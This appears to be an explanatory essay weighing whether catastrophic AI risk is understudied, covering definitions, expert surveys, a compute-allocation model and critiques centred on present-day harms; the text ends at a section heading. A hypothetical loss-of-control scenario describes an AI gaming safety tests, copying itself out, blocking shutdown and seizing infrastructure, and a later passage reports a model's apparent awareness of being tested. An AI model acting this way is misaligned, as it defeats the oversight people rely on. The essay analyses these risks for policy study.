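# Is catastrophic AI risk understudied, and why does global governance struggle to assess fast-moving technologies?

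## What "understudied" means for catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or comparable damage on a global scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Scholars began studying it in the early 2000s as part of wider research on threats to humanity. Governments have addressed it since 2023 through international summits, legislation and a scientific report to which more than 30 countries and international organisations send advisers.

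Researchers disagree about whether catastrophic AI risk is understudied. Many say there is too little research given what is at stake. Others say catastrophic risk already gets too much attention, and that the harms AI does today should come first. A third group objects to the kind of research rather than the amount, and says much of it is too vague or speculative to guide decisions.

Part of this disagreement is about words. "Understudied" can mean several things, and so can "catastrophic".

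### How bad is catastrophic?

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of death for a significant fraction of humanity, or of a comparable loss of well-being worldwide, from any cause, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent catastrophe of similar magnitude. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship as examples of such a catastrophe. Most writers treat existential risks as the extreme end of GCR. Catastrophic AI risk is the part of GCR that comes from AI, and in its worst forms it is existential.

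"Significant fraction" leaves the number open, and definitions vary widely. In 2008 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on its *Global Catastrophic Risks* web page, excluded an event with 10,000 deaths, included one with 10 million, and set no threshold in between. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, describes two stricter definitions. The Global Challenges Foundation proposed a loss of at least 10% of the world's population in 2016, and in 2022 Kemp and colleagues raised this to 25% and added severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The Black Death is one of the few events in history that would qualify. Covid-19 killed 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on higher estimates. The higher figure exceeds Oxford's 10 million but falls far short of 10% of humanity, about 800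 million people today.

Definitions for AI in particular start lower. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, applies the term "catastrophic risk" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A chemical attack that killed 60 people with a model's expert help would pass that threshold but would not count as a catastrophe in the GCR literature. Anyone counting the research on "catastrophic AI risk" therefore has to say which threshold they used, because a company's compliance work for SB 53 may count under one but not another.

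Scholars also disagree about how severe an outcome must be to count as an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, applied it in *Existential Risks* (2002) to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons does not meet this test, since humanity could recover. Bostrom calls such events "endurable", but adds that this does not make them acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this threshold is unnecessarily high and puts mass violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category.

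### Three scenarios

A misuse catastrophe could begin with a small group that wants to start an epidemic but has no trained virologist. An AI model supplies the expert guidance the group lacks. The group makes a pathogen that spreads between people and releases it, and millions die before a vaccine is ready. Chin breaks such a case into a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (the release) and a consequence (mass injury and death), and points out that the same capabilities serve medical research. It is uncertain how close this scenario is to reality. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). It is still hard to tell how much material obstacles hold novices back.

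A catastrophic accident can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose that electricity companies on several continents use AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, to balance supply and demand on their grids, and that all the agents run on the same underlying model. A solar storm produces readings unlike anything in the model's training data. The agents all make the same wrong correction, causing blackouts that last for weeks. Water pumps stop, then refrigeration, then the delivery of food and medicine. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents with a common base model may fail together in this way, but they found little evidence of it so far in systems already in use. Chin also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor faults in complex and tightly coupled systems can combine into a disaster even while each component appears to work as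 intended.

Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. In one scenario, a company relies on an AI system for much of its research, and a flaw in training has led the system to pursue a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions. The system passes safety tests because it behaves differently during them than in use. Later it copies itself to computers outside the company, blocks attempts to shut it down and takes over infrastructure on which billions of people depend. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an outcome like this: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at the level required. Some of the experts whose work they review consider human extinction from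 loss of control plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

Authors draw these categories differently. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) separates "rogue AIs" from accidents in careless organisations and adds a category for military and corporate races to build AI. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control and includes environmental and geopolitical risks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that much of the writing on AI loss of control might belong to the existential-risk literature, whether or not its authors use the term. Whether a paper on military competition over AI counts as part of the field could therefore depend on the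 scheme used.

### Where the field came from

Physicists of the early atomic age, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, warned that new science could bring catastrophe, and for decades most writing on the subject addressed the public and policymakers rather than other scholars. Bostrom's 2002 article gave scholars a single term for dangers as different as nuclear war, engineered viruses and "badly programmed superintelligence". His example of the last was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, converts the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) brought together 25 experts on threats from natural disasters to general AI. The same year, the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and has since closed, held a conference in Oxford on the same theme. Sundaram and Mani, who both work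 at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, date the founding of that centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute to 2011, the Global Challenges Foundation to 2012 and the Future of Life Institute to 2014. Philosophy dominated the field at first, but later researchers brought in other disciplines and paid more attention to how one failure sets off another.

### Four claims behind one word

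In the simplest sense, "understudied" means that a subject has few papers, few researchers and little funding. Bostrom made this claim about existential risks in 2002, when he wrote that there was more scholarly work on the life-habits of the dung fly. Counting can test the claim, but only if someone also says how much research would be enough. The field has grown a great deal since 2002.

"Understudied" may instead mean that catastrophic risk makes up a small share of AI research. That share can fall even in a year when the number of safety papers doubles, if work on making AI more capable grows faster. A low share is evidence about the discipline's priorities, but it does not establish that too few people are working on the problem.

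Another claim compares the amount of research with expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. This is close to what people in the field call neglectedness, or how few resources a problem receives for its size, which affects how much additional work can achieve. The probability is hard to estimate. Sundaram and Mani recount that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human intentions) at about 1 in 10 over a century, and that critics called his figures subjective. Estimates for volcanoes differ widely too. Ord gave a figure of 1 in 10,000, while Mani and a co-author, Cassidy, argued for 1 in 6. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, and Cassidy and Mani the recurrence of an eruption that could threaten civilisation.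 But anyone who divides research effort by expected harm has to choose between numbers like these, and that choice can decide whether a risk counts as understudied.

The last claim is that there may be plenty of research, but decision-makers cannot act on it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports a search of the AI literature for a definition of loss of control that enough researchers agreed on for policymakers to apply. The search failed because the definitions differed along several axes and could cover different ranges of outcomes. Chin similarly complains that writing on AI catastrophe seldom explains step by step how today's systems would cause one. More papers of the same sort would not help officials with either problem.

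One of these claims can be true while another is false. In a hypothetical country, researchers publish 10,000 papers on AI in a year, 500 of them on catastrophic risk. That is more than any ministry could read, so it would be odd to say that little research exists. But it is 5% of the total, which someone who thinks a fifth of AI research should go to safety can fairly call small.

Now suppose that the country's experts put the chance that AI kills 10 million people in the coming decade at 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, so there is one AI paper for every 20 expected deaths. The country also publishes 500 papers on drug-resistant infections, which the experts expect to kill 100,000 people over the same decade. That is one paper for every 200 expected deaths, so the infections are more neglected relative to expected harm. If the experts then raise the chance of the AI catastrophe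 to 1 in 10, its expected toll rises to 1 million, or 2,000 deaths per paper, and AI becomes the more neglected topic even though the number of papers has not changed.

The country's technology minister must decide whether to require companies to test their models before release. Of the 500 papers, 490 describe dangers in general terms or cover models that companies have already withdrawn. The other ten are about whether any test predicts harm, and each uses a different test. A minister in a neighbouring country with only 30 papers, 20 of them on a single well-chosen test, would have better evidence for this decision.

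### How research reaches governments

Universities, AI companies, non-profit organisations and government institutes all produce this research, and all four contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Its writers come from universities such as Oxford, Harvard and Stanford and from non-profits such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, help run the secretariat. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI are among the reviewers. The categories overlap. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, for example, lists a university, a research institute and a non-profit as his affiliations.

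Companies can study their most capable models (frontier AI) before anyone else sees them. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of such models. But companies also have commercial reasons to withhold important information, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Work outside the companies can be hard to find because, as Sundaram and Mani observe, much of it circulates as reports, forum posts and shared Google documents, which a search of academic journals would miss.

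One way research reaches government is through technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely consequences to inform public decisions. Analysts who work for a parliament or ministry gather the research, judge its reliability and explain what it means for a pending choice. California's SB 53 requires a narrow version of this. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers.

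A risk register is a government's working list of serious hazards, usually with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Officials use it to decide what to plan and stockpile for. Research has to yield at least a rough estimate to be useful for this, so a vivid scenario is not enough. The United States has many such lists, but in 2022 it went further with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires national disaster planning to account for global catastrophic risks. Sundaram and Mani note that the law's examples of these risks include threats from emerging technologies, and that the criteria for choosing the examples are unclear. They also find that governments and international bodies mostly handle catastrophic risks hazard by hazard, and that an institution may not recognise that something within its remit could become catastrophic.

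International scientific panels are a step removed from any single government. Governments initiated the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. A team of more than 30 writers synthesises published research for it, and outside specialists read early drafts. Government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil-society groups then comment on a consolidated draft, and the writers decide what to change. The report makes no policy recommendations. The United Nations has set up a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with a broader scope.

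One finding shows how research reaches governments. In 2025 researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model and found passages in its written reasoning that raised the possibility that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues reproduced two of these passages in a February 2026 report and warned governments that, as models more often distinguish tests from real use, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources then summarised the report's main conclusions on its *International AI safety report 2026* page. Australia's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, had sat on the report's advisory panel. Each of these steps takes months, during which the models change. This is an instance of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the institutions that govern it.

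Some research never becomes public. California's SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. The law exempts these summaries from the state's public-records act, so outside researchers cannot check or count them.

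## The view that too little research is done for the stakes

The argument that the stakes call for more research is older than today's AI systems. It originally covered every threat to humanity, of which AI was one.

### Counting the papers

In 2002 Bostrom compared scholarship on existential risk with scholarship on the dung fly, but gave no figures. A bar chart in his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) shows how many papers the academic database Scopus listed in August 2012 for "dung beetle", "Star Trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". *Endgame Philosophy* puts the counts at 900 for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction.

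The comparison is weaker than it looks. Nearly every paper on dung beetles contains the words "dung beetle", but a paper on nuclear winter or engineered smallpox may never mention human extinction. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that much academic work bears on individual existential risks, but says that work on existential risk as such was rare. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* objected that somebody will devote a career to any topic. On that view, 900 beetle papers don't show that anyone ranked beetles above human survival. The chart is also 14 years old and does not separate AI from other threats. *Democratising Risk*, a later book chapter, describes the study of existential risk as still relatively small but much expanded, with hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding for its institutions.

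Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is another standard reference for this view, mainly for its argument about the size of the stakes. If Ord is right that the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI is about 1 in 10, even a field several times larger than the one Bostrom counted could be too small.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the case for AI specifically in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. *Science* published the paper in May 2024, and its 25 authors include several of the best-known researchers in machine learning. They wrote that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were on safety, citing a February 2022 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, and an online almanac they consulted in February 2024. The figure predates much of the field's recent growth and depends on how those two sources decided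 which papers were about safety.

The same paper calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Comparing this target with the 1–3% does not show that safety research should grow more than tenfold, because the 1–3% is a share of papers rather than spending, and a company can spend heavily on safety and publish little. The target would also cover work on bias and on including the values of different populations, which falls outside catastrophic risk. The authors justify it by the stakes and do not calculate what each extra dollar would achieve.

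### Why markets and states would underfund the work

There is a reason to expect too little research, even without knowing how much would be enough. Bostrom describes protection from existential risk as a global public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's safety does not use up another's. According to economic theory, markets undersupply such goods because whoever pays for them captures only a small part of the benefit.

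The same holds for a single state. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's population could spend $1 billion on research that averts $10 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over everyone on Earth. The world would gain a net $9 billion, but the country's own share of the benefit would be $400 million, so a finance ministry that counts only national benefits would reject the project. Other governments face similar incentives, and each would prefer that another government paid.

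Bostrom adds that a world government would have the problem too, because most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival have not been born and cannot offer the present generation anything in return. This part of the argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for an AI-enabled epidemic that kills 10 million people but leaves civilisation standing, since most of the people helped by preventing it are already alive and can vote.

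The gap between private and public benefit is even wider for companies. A more capable model brings its developer revenue. If the developer delays the model to make it safer, it may lose customers to a rival, while the delay would mostly benefit people who are not its customers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, call this a collective-action problem. They surveyed 272 AI experts, who rated users and the general public as the groups most vulnerable to AI risks. The experts assigned the most responsibility for reducing these risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

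Companies still have some reasons to pay for safety. The experts rated developers themselves as moderately to highly vulnerable, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. Some safety research also improves the product, because customers will pay more for a model that reliably follows instructions. The theory therefore predicts that the shortage is worst in work no customer would pay for, such as testing whether a future model could evade its operators, but it does not predict how large the shortage is.

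### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A government or foundation with a fixed budget also has to choose between risks, all of which may be underfunded. People who hold this view commonly combine neglectedness with importance (the amount of harm at stake) and tractability (how far extra work would reduce that harm). They multiply the three factors, so a vast problem that nobody can do anything about gets no priority. Bostrom had already used part of this idea in his 2002 article, where he counted a risk as more serious, other things equal, if human action could significantly change its probability.

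Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising questions, and later arrivals work on what remains. In a simple model, every doubling of the number of researchers removes the same fraction of the harm, so the next researcher's contribution is proportional to the expected harm divided by the number already at work.

Suppose risk A has an expected harm of 100 and 1,000 researchers, while risk B has an expected harm of 10 and 10 researchers. Harm divided by researchers is 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so the next researcher does ten times as much good on B, although A is the larger problem. This advantage shrinks as people move from A to B, and disappears when A has about 918 researchers and B about 92, the same ten-to-one ratio as the harms. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management,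 likewise advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm.

B's ten researchers are about 1% of the total, but that share alone does not show that B needs more people. Another risk, C, could also have ten researchers but an expected harm of only 0.05. Its ratio of harm to researchers would be 0.005, and the next researcher would do twenty times as much good on A. Likewise, we cannot conclude from the 1–3% in *Science* that too little research is done unless we also estimate the harm.

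Tractability can also reverse the ranking. If doubling the staff on B removes one-twentieth of the fraction of harm that doubling the staff on A would, B's score falls from 1 to 0.05 and A ranks higher. The assumption of diminishing returns can also fail in a very young field. The tenth researcher may achieve more than the fifth did if ten people are enough to build shared tests and check one another's results.

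### How experts rate the harm

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, recently surveyed experts to estimate the harm from 24 AI risks, ranging from privacy loss to loss of control. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, see what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025. Each expert rated only risks within their expertise, spreading probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030.

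"Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

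Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table gives the averages for five of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
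| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. If the numbers are even roughly right, catastrophic AI risk is a very important problem.

There are several reasons to treat these percentages with caution. The threshold is far lower than those in the literature on global catastrophic risk. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, and one very costly cyberattack could reach it without killing anyone. The experts may also have pictured different events, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the deaths, dollars and intangible harms at each level may not be equivalent. The categories overlap as well. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use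 AI to attack, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from the same abilities through misuse, misalignment or accident. One AI-assisted bioweapon could fit both, so the percentages can't simply be added together. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief rather than as calibrated frequencies.

Estimates are much lower when catastrophe is defined more strictly. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that counted only events that kill about 800 million people. Participants put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Part of the gap comes from the higher threshold, and part may come from who answered, since the researchers accept that biases may have inflated their panel's judgements. In one tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the century at roughly 3%.

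The panel also disagreed about which risks were most worrying. When asked to name the three that concerned them most, 26.8% of the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks, and no other risk reached 25%. A funder who accepted these ratings would know that AI risk deserves attention but have little guidance on which part to study first.

### What more safety research might buy

Ratings of harm don't measure how much research would reduce it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models this for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. An AI company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and paying customers. Gan asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from capability research or from serving customers.

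The model covers a period of 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At any moment the danger of losing control is

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up with every month that people use a model of a given capability. Each gain in capability adds step risk, however slowly the gain arrives. Raising S, the stock of safety knowledge, by 0.69 halves all later hazard. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

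Gan takes the main risk estimates from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Compute doubles every six months. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. The danger ends at the end of the 18 months. A regulator minimises the risk under two limits: customers may lose no more than about two months' worth of services, measured at the period's average, and no advance in capability may come more than 12 months late.

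If customers give up the compute and safety keeps a constant share of 14.8%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the company uses more of the safety compute early. Knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, and customers lose less because there is less compute to give up at that stage. If the initial risk is 25%, the early-weighted schedule lowers it to 14%. Under this schedule, more than a third of compute goes to safety at first, and the share returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. The initial share is similar to the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for in *Science*, but they wanted a lasting share of research budgets rather than Gan's temporary share of one company's compute.

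The compute could instead come from capability research. That slows progress, which leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate but prolongs exposure to models already in use. It also delays the finished system and its benefits to customers. Which source is better depends mainly on what happens to the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end. If customers can then use more than 63.5% of all compute, the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If they can use less, some should come from capability research too.

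Other assumptions can reverse this answer, including the share of compute that capability research takes at the start. If that share is above 64%, slowing research is the cheaper option regardless of what customers can use. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than serving paying customers, and concludes from those accounts that capability research should bear the cost. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

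Whether Gan's model shows that too little safety research is done depends most on how productive that research is assumed to be. Gan sets this value so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and says that this choice makes safety research productive. The fall from 75% to 51% follows from that choice, so it is not evidence that safety research works. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research would increase the risk in Gan's model, because slower progress would keep dangerous AI models in use for longer without making them safer. The model also covers only one regulated company and leaves out its rivals' responses.

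### The probabilities are guesses

One objection to the whole argument is that nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, and the published estimates support this objection. For example, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay contest entry, estimates a 12% chance of existential catastrophe if, by 2070, developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.

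The calculation starts from two forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction website. Users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying the two gives 17%. The essay divides this by 65%, its figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, to get 26%. It then estimates that humanity would never recover from a little under half of such catastrophes, which gives 12%.

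Dividing by 65% is valid only if every AI catastrophe happens in a world that has AGI by 2070. The essay also points out that its result matches a 12% figure from Metaculus alone, but both calculations begin with the same 17%, so the match adds little support. It acknowledges using best guesses without ranges of uncertainty. It also describes how much specialists can disagree. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the question of whether AI would seize power into a series of steps, and reviewers gave their own probabilities for them. Their highest answer was roughly a million times their lowest.

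Bostrom replies that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify. He uses "probability" to mean how confident a reasonable person should be, given present evidence. Someone who cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion has good reason to stay out, even without statistics on lions in caves. He adds that reassuring calculations may contain mistakes. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a fatal flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

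This is a good answer to anyone who would treat the risk as zero, but it is much less useful for ranking the risk against others. In the example of risks A and B, B still ranks above A as long as its expected harm is overstated by no more than a factor of ten, but the reviewers disagreed by far more than that. The possibility of error should also reduce confidence in very high estimates, such as the 75% in Gan's main scenario.

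Some decisions hardly depend on the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the tipping point stays at 63.5% whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, 25%, 10% or 5%. Where a decision does depend on the probability, disagreement about it is a reason for more research. Bostrom suggests that funding analysis of many risks and ways to reduce them may be the most cost-effective step available.

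### Tiny chances of vast harm

Another objection concerns Bostrom's own arithmetic. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 future people could live on it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives. Bostrom also gives far larger totals that include space settlement and minds that run on computers.

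With numbers like these, almost anything can look justified. A government could defend a war that kills 50 million people by claiming that victory would lower the risk of extinction by 1 chance in 100 million, and no one could check whether it had. Bostrom concedes that theories that add up value in this way have unresolved problems with tiny probabilities. He offers his principle, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, only as a rule of thumb. He also warns that speculation about risk could serve as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties. *Endgame Philosophy* goes further and traces genocidal thinking to attempts to solve existential risk once and for all.

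The case for more AI safety research does not depend on this arithmetic. The lowest tournament figure, a 0.01% chance by 2030 of an event that kills 800 million people, implies an expected toll of 80,000 deaths, all of them people alive today or born within a few years. At 0.35%, the expected toll is 2.8 million. A research programme that removed 1% of the lower risk would save 800 lives in expectation, and a government could compare its cost with that of road safety or vaccination in the usual way. Such a comparison can justify a large research budget, but it does not support putting existential risk above every other aim, let alone using coercion to reduce it.

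### Small because intractable

A field can also be small because capable people looked at its problems and saw no way to make progress. In that case, more money would achieve little, even if the field is neglected.

Bengio and colleagues accept part of this in their *Science* paper. Developers can often make a model more capable by training it with more compute, but they cannot expect to solve the main safety problems that way. Some of these problems may need breakthroughs, and Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve them in time. They reply that researchers have done comparatively little work on many of these problems, so more effort may still reduce the risk.

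The reply is more convincing for some of the research they list than for the rest. They call for better tests of dangerous capabilities, because the tests at the time were spot-checks that could show a model was dangerous but not reliably show it was safe. More people could write more tests and try them on more models. They also want to understand how large models work inside, but adding a hundred researchers to that work might make no difference until one of them has the right idea.

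Bostrom gives other reasons why the field was small in 2013. Many of its main concepts were new, its questions crossed disciplines, and the largest risks did not suit standard scientific methods. He also feared that new money would go to minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study. If he was right, a funder could double the number of researchers without increasing research on the most neglected questions.

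Saeri and colleagues' panel expected pragmatic mitigations to bring the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities down from 21.5% to 12%, so it evidently thought that effort could reduce the risks. But the question covered everything that companies and governments might do, and research is only part of that. The largest reductions were also for risks that started high, and the authors cannot tell whether the experts considered those risks easier to reduce or whether higher estimates could simply fall further.

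Safety research can be difficult and still reduce risk. When Gan cuts its productivity to a tenth, extra safety compute still lowers the risk, whether that compute is diverted from customers or from capability research. The objection therefore holds only if additional researchers would learn almost nothing, and the small size of the field is not evidence of that.

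## The view that catastrophic risk already gets too much attention

Critics of the argument for more catastrophic-risk research say that the neglected problems are the harms AI already causes, and that talk of extinction deepens the neglect. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on risk assessment, quotes the editorial and disputes it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a milder view from the UK's House of Lords. The Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but did not rule out a catastrophe.

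These critics usually claim both that present harms get too little research and that attention to catastrophic risk is part of the reason. Each claim needs its own evidence, because present harms could be badly neglected even if catastrophic-risk research had never taken funding from research on them.

### The case for harms that have already happened

The best argument for putting present harms first is that they are already happening. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society research institute, cites several documented cases. Face-analysis software made more errors for some groups than for others, a health algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients, and language models made covertly racist judgements about people based on their dialect. An investigator can count the patients affected, trace the cause and check whether a correction helped,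 but researchers studying AI takeover can do nothing comparable.

The people harmed also tend to have little power. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that anyone who believes in precaution should apply it to risks that are already measurable and fall disproportionately on vulnerable people. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to poorer countries and accuses wealthy groups that stress existential risk of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Donors who fund work on extinction risk are protecting themselves as well as everyone else, but they are unlikely to be refused housing because of a faulty algorithm. Bostrom's argument about public goods has a counterpart here, because a company gains little from research that protects people who are not its customers and cannot afford to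 sue.

AI ethics researchers also compete for money, recruits and officials' attention with researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the ethics researchers' grievances. They believe the alignment side is better organised, recruits more students, places sympathisers in influential posts and has shaped how governments respond to AI. Many people who spent their careers on algorithmic harms struggled to get funding. Some on the alignment side deny that this imbalance exists.

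Company policies are firmer evidence of priorities. Silva and Oduro examine developers' policies on when a dangerous capability should trigger extra safeguards. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for discrimination. Under most of these policies, a model that could help build a chemical weapon would trigger extra safeguards, but one that systematically disadvantaged Black housing applicants would not. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

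*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains how a definition could produce this result more widely. If institutions define "safety" as preventing catastrophes from future systems, projects on present harms automatically get lower priority, and politicians stop consulting specialists in those harms. Developers could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

Some people who worry about extinction openly rank it above other dangers. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but where the next grant should go also depends on tractability.

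### What companies leave unstudied

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, asked whether research covers AI products once they are in everyday use. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in use, and credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors.

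After that adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities had 3,578. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched any of the high-risk topics. The companies had nine papers on medical settings and eight on misinformation, while the universities had 53 on each. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Yet by April 2025 Character.ai faced lawsuits over chatbots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The companies concentrated their research on training models to behave well and on testing them, mostly before release, and had largely left the study of bias to academics.

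These percentages are rough. The listed medical search terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. It also picked up papers that have little to do with risk, since only 26% of the medical matches and 18% of the financial ones were safety papers. The total is unclear too, because the published breakdown reaches 9,439 only by adding the 1,178 safety papers to a row labelled as all generative AI research. Safety papers therefore make up either 12% or 14% of the total. Even so, the search found only eight papers on misinformation, and correcting these problems is unlikely to reveal a large literature on it.

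The reason for the gap is harder to establish. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, which place the danger in the model itself rather than in how a business uses it, but their counts cannot separate the two causes. A company afraid of lawsuits has reason not to publish on addictive chatbots, even if nobody there thinks about extinction. Universities have no such product to protect, yet they did only slightly better. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of how people use their systems, so outsiders often lack the data to study harm in use.

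### Safety, ethics and race at ten conferences

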